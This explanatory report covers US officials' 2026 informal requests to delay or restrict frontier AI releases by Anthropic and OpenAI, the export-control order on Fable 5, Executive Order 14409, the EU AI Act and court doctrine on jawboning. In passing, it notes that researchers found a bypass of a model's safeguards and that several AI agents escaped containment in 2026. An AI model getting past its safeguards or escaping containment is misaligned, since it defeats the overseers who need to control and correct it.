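# How AI developers should respond to informal government requests to delay a release

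## What is an informal request to delay a release?

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to limit the initial release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

An informal request is one in which an official asks a company to do something or refrain from it, without a binding order and with no penalty stated in law for refusing. The official may seek to postpone a release, limit who gets the model, or stagger access. Governments direct these requests at frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In 2026, officials were mostly worried about hacking. A model that finds software flaws quickly is useful both to people who repair them and to attackers who exploit them, and officials wanted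 to be sure that the safeguards were good enough before attackers got the model.

Because there was no binding order, OpenAI could have declined and launched anyway. The administration took the same view. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when OpenAI widened access in July, a White House official disputed that anyone had given it a "green light", because it needed no such permission. Even with no penalty stated in law, though, a government has many ways to make things harder for a company that refuses.

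### The ladder of official pressure

Officials have softer and harder tools than a request, and a developer needs to know which one it has in its hands. In rising order of force:

1. A question. Two days before the GPT-5.6 launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. A question only seeks information, but one that comes this late also tells the company what the official would prefer.
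2. A request. The ask that the two White House offices made of OpenAI is the plain case.
3. A request with a hinted penalty. An official asks for a delay and, in the same conversation, brings up the company's federal contracts. Sometimes nobody needs to voice the hint. Earlier in 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over its limits on military use, as Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* recounts, and every other AI company had watched.
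4. An is-informed letter. This is a private, binding notice from the US Commerce Department that a company needs an export license for a named activity. Chip companies received such letters in 2022, ahead of a public rule on sales to China, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).
5. A statutory order. An agency commands or forbids something under a power that a statute gives it, and the statute sets the penalty. The European Commission can now restrict the sale of an AI model in this way.
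6. A court order. A judge commands, and whoever disobeys is in contempt. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar material.

Jawboning is the common name for officials using persuasion or veiled threats to get a private party to do something the officials have not ordered or cannot order. It covers both plain requests and requests that hint at a penalty. American courts look for the line between lawful persuasion and unlawful coercion somewhere between those two.

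Officials can move to a binding order without going through every milder step first. Anthropic received a binding directive about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12, about two weeks before OpenAI's much gentler treatment became public. A mild notice is also often a sign that a stricter one could follow. The Commerce Department bureau that polices exports has its own escalating series of notices, which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) set out: "supplier list" letters, Project Guardian requests, "red flag" letters and finally is-informed letters. Another firm, Steptoe, warned clients that any of these notices may mean closer scrutiny of the transactions it concerns. The force of a request therefore depends partly on its wording and partly on what the official making it, or a colleague, could do next.

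### Who does the asking

Five US bodies matter here.

- The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. This office was one of the two that approached OpenAI.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, was the other. Michael Kratsios directs it, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes.
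- The Commerce Department administers export controls on civilian goods with military uses. Of the five, only Commerce can send an is-informed letter.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is Commerce's testing center for AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the government, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
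- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as dangerous enough in cyber matters to deserve special handling.

Neither White House office can order a company to hold back a product. The Commerce Department has something close to that power, which is presumably why a conversation with Lutnick in the same week mattered more than one would expect from his formal role in AI policy.

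The testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This makes it harder for a developer to distinguish a testing body's technical findings from the wishes of the president's staff.

### What "release" covers

Developers usually release their most capable models in stages, giving access to a small group of users first and then to more users in steps. A request to "delay the release" could refer to any of these steps, and they differ greatly in how much the developer can undo afterward.

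| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and automated agents | All access, at any time |
| Trusted partners | A chosen list of outside organizations | Access, but not what partners have already made or learned |
| Paid interface | Customers who connect their own software to the model | Access, at the price of breaking customers' products |
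| General availability | Any ordinary customer | Access, with far more people affected |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing |

The last row differs in kind from the others because a developer cannot recall weights once other people have copies. Weights are the statistical parameters that drive a model's behavior, as Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains. Anyone with a copy can run the model on private machines, remove its protections and pass it on. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) prefer "open spectrum AI" to "open source AI" because such systems are free and public only to some degree. For instance, a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data. The weights matter most for the purpose of a delay.

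With the other steps, the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Switching it off does not undo everything, because a working attack that somebody wrote with the model's help on the first day will still work. But the company can at least limit the harm from a mistaken release if it notices quickly, so a request to wait seems easier to justify, other things equal, before the weights are released than before a paid interface opens.

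A developer can also offer a model through its commercial products before general release. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI served the model through its paid interface and its coding tool, Codex, but only to selected organizations, with ChatGPT users to follow, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Anthropic instead released related models to different groups. It gave Mythos to select partners in April, as The Information reported, and never to the public, but it did put Fable, which has the same origins, on general release, as the security researcher Alex Stamos explained to Tech Policy Press.

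Internal use gets the least attention because nobody outside the developer sees it. A developer can agree to every request about customers and still run thousands of copies of the model on its own research. After several AI agents escaped containment in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for US law at the legal research institute LawAI, called for "greater visibility into internal deployments." None of the requests to OpenAI in June covered internal use.

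### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, three weeks before OpenAI got its request, President Trump signed the closest thing to a set of rules for such requests, Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers releases, gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things.

One is a test, set out in Section 3(a), which calls for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The test does not consider a model's skill at biology or persuasion. Since the criteria are secret, developers may not know beforehand whether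 their model passes the threshold, and the public cannot comment on them, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out. OpenAI would have preferred a civilian evaluator and proposed CAISI in a policy paper published the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

The other is a "voluntary framework" under section 3(b), through which developers "would be able to" do the following:

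- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model, under confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, for as long as 30 days ahead of its planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days run before trusted partners get the model, and general availability comes later still. Section 3 sets no limit on how long the trusted-partner stage may last, and the request held GPT-5.6 at that stage. Section 3 also has no procedure for when the government tests a model and dislikes the result. It doesn't provide for a request to wait longer, a duty to give reasons or an appeal.

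Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the release of new AI models. A developer could fairly quote this disclaimer to an official who spoke as if approval were necessary. But it applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) leaves intact any "authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", including export controls. Section 5(c) also rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so a company cannot sue to enforce the disclaimer.

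Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how voluntary the framework would be in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, compared it with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 and judged the American approach "comparatively light-touch". They found no penalty for staying out, but thought that companies that did might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and being selected as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray expected the framework to become more binding, because a voluntary arrangement tends to become the standard of care once most competitors take part, and holdouts face informal pressure.

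Events have given the second reading more support. White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready, and the government had to approve each of the model's roughly 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The order refers only to collaborating on a list. The agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

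A second voluntary measure is the accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Stan reported that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. The dated commitments do not cover the timing of releases.

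### What the US government could compel

Export control was the legally enforceable tool. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for any activity that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. This notice, called an is-informed letter, is addressed to an individual company. It names the items or activities covered and the policy for judging license applications, which may range from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, according to Venable (2024). It can cover products that no export rule previously covered. A company that proceeds without the license violates the export regulations, just as it would if the requirement were in a public rule, and the Act allows fines of up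 to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations. Congress also exempted these decisions from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court.

An export rule can stop a release at home because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if that person is in California. A trade consultant told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that this is why Commerce's 2025 suspensions of some China-related licenses reached foreign employees of American firms. Under the same rule, a developer whose chatbot has millions of users of unknown nationality has little choice except to turn it off. The June 12 directive to Anthropic barred access by any foreign national anywhere, and Anthropic disabled both models. The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security thought the 2018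 Act was the most likely basis and called the breadth of the order unprecedented.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is much less suited to delaying a release. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the government collect information from industry. In a 2023 order, President Biden used this power to require developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act is naturally used to obtain a product that a company would rather not supply, though an inventive government lawyer might try to use the allocation power to keep a model from ordinary customers.

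### The European contrast

The European Commission has had an explicit procedure since August 2, 2026, when the EU's AI Act began to let it fine providers of general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks). The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers there. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

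Article 93 uses the verb "request", but on the ladder above this is a statutory order, because a provider that refuses can be fined. Commission officials can also informally ask a provider to wait, but the provider could look up what the Commission may do if it refuses, on what grounds, and how large the fine could be. OpenAI had no comparable text to consult in June. Britain is closer to the American position. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release on a voluntary basis, although Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalized than anything in the US framework.

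## What have governments asked AI developers to do, and how did they answer?

Between April and September 2026, US officials asked Anthropic or OpenAI at least five times to restrict access to a model. The companies complied, or appear to have complied, with four. The exception was a June 12 demand that Anthropic take down Fable 5, which the Commerce Department followed with a binding order the same afternoon. Most of what the public knows about these talks comes from anonymous officials and people close to the companies, who contradict each other on some important points.

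### Spring 2026: wider access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in early April but judged it too dangerous to release generally, because it could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 launch partners so they could repair their own systems first. It then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with US security agencies (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

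Anthropic next proposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, and the White House objected. An administration official, speaking anonymously about private conversations, confirmed on April 29 that members of the administration had told the company they disagreed with the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives two reasons for officials' opposition. The first was security, which had already been breached when a small group of unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The second was computing power, as officials feared that Anthropic could not serve the new partners without slowing down the government's own use. This second reason seems a much weaker ground for asking a company to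 hold back a security tool from other people, because it reflects the government's interest as a big customer.

In public, Anthropic disputed only the point about computing power. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a deployment, and that its leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company was fighting the "supply chain risk" label in court. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised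 licensing regime."

The standoff lasted about five weeks. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the program would extend to roughly 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. That was about twice the expansion that officials had opposed in April. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, which may have helped end the standoff, but neither side publicly explained what had changed.

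The understanding began to break down almost at once. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecom firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut the firm off, and a source close to the company said Anthropic did so quickly. Other news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

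According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls over this firm, but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic revoked access without any such threat. Either way, Anthropic lost trust over the episode. The Post reports that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### June 12 to July 1: the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

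Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, but it had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. The company also says it had the government's explicit approval.

Two days after the launch, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, warned the administration that its researchers had found a safeguard bypass, a way of getting a model to do what its protections should block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him on to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's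 Fable* (2026). Events then moved quickly on Friday, June 12 (times are Eastern):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, without success.
- At 1 p.m., the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". An Anthropic source said the caller offered no further details.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the export control directive.
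- By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

This episode also began with an informal request, which officials turned into an order when Anthropic did not agree. The two sides dispute how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "this is not a real issue". A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve anything.

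These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. According to Anthropic, its officials argued that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models. The company may have seen this as a technical discussion, but it would have sounded much like a refusal to an official with a 90-minute deadline.

Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the directive, which warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had phoned Amodei beforehand, at Trump's direction. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called back that night to say that the terms effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

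Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a different concern, suspected Chinese access to Mythos. A better filter on Fable 5 would not address that access, so it mattered which problem the government had in mind.

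Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. The complaint is strange because the order's provisions on releases are voluntary, Trump had signed it only ten days earlier, and the agencies had not yet built the framework it called for.

Anthropic complied, but the same evening it publicly disagreed that a narrow bypass justified recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It predicted that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic focused on negotiating.

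By Sunday the company's senior technical staff were in Washington, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official said that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved everything, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. The National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Treasury also took part. One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than expected for a single technical issue. Agency heads then gradually approved the fixes, which suggests that no official other than the president could have ended the matter alone.

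On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic had made a technical change by then. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the same announcement the company made four commitments to the government:

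- It would give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It would promptly notify officials of significant bypasses and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
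- It would work toward a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

It is unclear whether officials demanded any of this. Anthropic described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it might well have offered some of them anyway. But it was negotiating while its best models were off the market, which made suggestions harder to turn down.

One source familiar with the government's thinking said that if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause Fable 5 at the start, "this would have never happened". The source obviously had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible as a description of how these officials behaved, and other developers presumably drew the same conclusion.

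### June 24 to July 9: OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The day after the Fable 5 takedown, an administration official told Axios that anything at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. The next such model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that a source told CNN the company and the administration both regarded it as "on par" with Mythos.

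OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month, including in meetings that its chief executive, Sam Altman, held at the White House in early June. It thought it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect to need government approval for each customer or to launch with only around 20 partners, Axios reported.

The two White House offices that made the request cited security concerns while the administration was still building its testing framework. But in its published assessment, OpenAI placed the model below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI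 and the government therefore agreed to some extent on staging the release, and disagreed more about who would choose the users.

Altman told staff on Wednesday, June 24, that OpenAI would accept the limits because this was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. He also spoke with Lutnick that day, but accounts of the conversation differ. Axios' source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Lutnick called to warn Altman against releasing the model publicly without agency approval, even though OpenAI had already agreed to the delay.

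That is the difference between a question and a request with a hinted penalty. The distinction may not have mattered much to Altman. The same official had sent Anthropic the directive twelve days earlier, so even a polite question from him would have carried a good deal of weight.

OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 and objected to it in the same post. The company said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI called its agreement a short-term step and said it expected broader availability in the coming weeks. It said the government supported the wider launch unless the additional testing raised concerns.

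Unlike Anthropic on June 12, OpenAI therefore had a public understanding of roughly when the restriction would end and what could prolong it. But the date was only OpenAI's hope, so the company would have had no promise to cite if the government had asked for another month.

The hope proved accurate. After daily technical discussions with the government, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. His praise is some evidence that the testing was real, but the evidence is weak without details of the changes, and he was praising officials who would probably review his next model.

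#### Who approved the users of GPT-5.6?

The participants described the government's role in three ways within about two weeks:

| Speaker | Audience | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 25 | OpenAI's staff, in a memo | It was "approving access customer by customer" during the preview |
| OpenAI, June 26 | The public | It received word of which partners were taking part |
| White House, early July | The press | It neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model |

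The White House statement in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* does not strictly contradict Altman's memo, because it concerned the decision to release the model, while Altman was describing which customers could join the preview. A government could approve 20 customers one at a time and then take no formal position on the launch. It could also let the company understand that it had no further concerns, which is all OpenAI needed.

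The memo and the public post are harder to reconcile. Telling the government who your partners are is compatible with the government approving them, but a reader of the post alone would not guess that officials had a veto. The memo is probably closer to what happened, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the initial companies. Altman was explaining to employees why so few customers would get the model, and he may have had some reason to blame Washington for an unpopular decision. But OpenAI had stronger reasons to keep the public post vague, because it was still negotiating and the administration did not want its voluntary process to look like licensing.

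After July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that the government had begun approving the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The White House again said participation was voluntary, and CNBC's sources again disagreed.

### September: American testers before British ones

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

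A senior US official gave Politico two justifications. The first was to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and the second was that "they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In June, however, Anthropic listed the British institute among those who had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, which is a little hard to reconcile with the official's claim unless US agencies had gone first each time.

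Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use it. OpenAI's response is less clear.

The request did not visibly delay any public launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before Politico's story, as Kelly reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The British stood to lose their usual access to models before public release. The request was unusual among the five because officials had justified the earlier ones by the danger of a model reaching the wrong people, whereas here they were keeping it from a friendly government's safety testers. If the institute would have caught a problem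 that the Americans missed, complying made the release somewhat less safe.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request, so that US developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal came 17 days after the request became public, though Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September. It followed pressure from Britain, whose AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The restored access covered Google DeepMind's models as well as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that the restriction may have been wider than first reported.

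Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while a Reuters story in The Straits Times uses "requested" for the same event. The difference is understandable, since the companies seem to have treated the request much as they would an order.

### An older case: Meta and the Irish regulator

European data protection authorities asked AI developers for delays well before the White House did. In the best-known case, Meta was about to start training its AI models in June 2024 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult users in Europe, and the privacy group noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator under EU data protection law, asked the company on behalf of other European authorities to hold off.

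Meta announced a pause on June 14, less than two weeks before it had planned to begin training. It said it was disappointed, maintained that its approach was lawful, and warned that it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe without the data. The request about training therefore also delayed the assistant's launch there.

The pause lasted about eleven months, far longer than any delay the White House obtained in 2026. During that time, the Irish regulator sought an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, on when developers may use personal data for AI models. The board issued it in December 2024. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training, notify users and give them a form for objecting. The Irish regulator said in May that Meta had improved the notices, the form and its safeguards, and told the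 company to report back in October. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training but lost on May 23, and Meta began training a few days later.

Meta's pause ended once the legal question behind it was answered, though Meta could reasonably complain that eleven months is a long time in AI. The regulator also had legal powers to back its request. In August 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and made that commitment permanent in September. In June 2023, Google had postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after the same regulator complained that it had seen too little information about privacy. Bard launched there about a month later.

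### Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers in 2026

The US government asked mainly Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back particular models. The May agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI covered testing, not delay, and a spokesperson said at the time that the older testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta and xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX, released updated models the same week that OpenAI finally released GPT-5.6.

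The simplest explanation is that the government decides which developers to ask by how capable their models are. An administration official said in June that other companies' models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and a source said the government intervened on GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like". If so, a developer can expect its first request when its model reaches that level.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that at an August 4 meeting with technology leaders, the administration worked on a review process that would apply only to "closed" models, which the developer keeps under tight control. The process would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not the open models that Meta and Nvidia are developing. This exemption is odd, because publishing a model's weights is the one kind of release a developer cannot undo. Chinese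 developers of open models would also fall outside the process, and the White House has much less to offer or threaten them with.

### The episodes compared

| Episode | Who asked, and how | Stated reason | Company's answer | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Mythos access, April 2026 | White House, in private talks | Security; computing power for government use | Anthropic disputed the computing point and kept talking | About 5 weeks; a larger expansion on June 2 |
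| Telecom firm's Mythos access, spring 2026 | US government; accounts differ on whether it made a threat | Suspected ties to China | Anthropic cut off access quickly | Ended with the cutoff |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Officials by phone, then a binding Commerce directive | Safeguard bypass, without written details | Anthropic did not withdraw the models when asked, then obeyed the order under protest | Order stood 18 days; lifted after a new filter, alongside four commitments |
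| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices; a call from Lutnick | "Mythos-like" cyber capability | OpenAI agreed and objected publicly | 13-day preview; broad release on July 9 |
| UK testing, September 2026 | Office of the National Cyber Director | Secure US systems first | Anthropic appears to have complied; OpenAI's response is unclear | At least 17 days; reversed by October 11 after British lobbying |
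| Meta's AI training, June 2024 | Irish data regulator, with legal powers in reserve | Privacy of European users | Meta paused and said it was disappointed | About 11 months; training began in May 2025 with added safeguards |

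## When does a request become unlawful coercion?

Under American law, an informal request becomes unlawful when an official uses coercion, rather than persuasion, to punish or suppress speech. Officials can argue for a delay as forcefully as they like, and even an outright threat may fall outside the First Amendment if it stops something other than speech. Courts developed this rule in disputes over paperback novels, gun advocacy and social media posts, and none appears to have applied it yet to the release of an AI model.

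### Three Supreme Court cases

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission created to protect the morals of young people could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it wrote to Silverstein, a wholesale distributor, listing titles it found objectionable and asking for his "cooperation". It told him that the police had the same lists, and in one letter it wrote that cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution". A police officer usually visited soon after a letter arrived to ask what Silverstein had done. He received at least 35 of these notices and withdrew the listed books.

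Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could legally ignore. The Court agreed that ignoring it would have broken no law, but held that his compliance was not voluntary, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It also objected that the letters bypassed the protections of a criminal trial. Publishers got no hearing, no judge reviewed the commission's decisions, and the commission never explained what was wrong with a title. But the Court did not rule out officials consulting a company privately if they genuinely want to help it comply with a valid law.

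Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that substantial businesses with competent lawyers could refuse and let a court decide. OpenAI has better lawyers than a Rhode Island book wholesaler, but it also has much more to lose from displeasing an official.

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers. According to the NRA's complaint, she met executives of Lloyd's of London in February 2018, shortly after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and went through technical violations in their business. She told them her department would be less interested in these if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and financial institutions to review their relationships with the NRA.

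The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff has to show conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Two parts of the reasoning matter for AI developers:

- An inducement can coerce just as a threat can. Vullo had offered to look the other way. An official who offers quick clearance of a developer's next model, in return for a delay of this one, may be doing something similar.
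- A real violation does not excuse the official. Some of the NRA's insurance did break New York law, but Vullo still could not use her enforcement powers to stifle its advocacy. By the same logic, a real flaw in a model's safeguards would not protect an official who was using it to silence the company.

Four weeks later, the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard such a case can be to bring. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. Some of the officials' messages were fairly menacing. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." The White House had also publicly raised possible changes to antitrust law and to the platforms' legal protections.

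The Court voted six to three to overturn a preliminary injunction against the officials, without deciding whether any of this was coercion. It held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the legal right to seek such an order, because they had not shown that officials caused the removals. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 content before most of the communications started. A plaintiff must link a particular official to a particular platform's decision about a particular topic. Because these plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials were likely to cause more removals.

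The lawsuit went back to the lower courts and ended in a settlement in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits* (2026) condemned "unlawful government coercion of social media companies". The consent decree, quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening social media companies with punishment to get protected speech removed. The decree does not cover the White House offices that approached OpenAI three months later.

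### The four factors

Lower courts have turned these principles into four factors, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2024 as a useful but incomplete guide:

1. The official's choice of words and tone.
2. The official's regulatory power over the target.
3. Whether the target perceived a threat.
4. Whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, called this perhaps the most important.

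No single factor decides a case. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to stress that the factors are merely "guideposts" and that the real question is whether the official coerced anyone.

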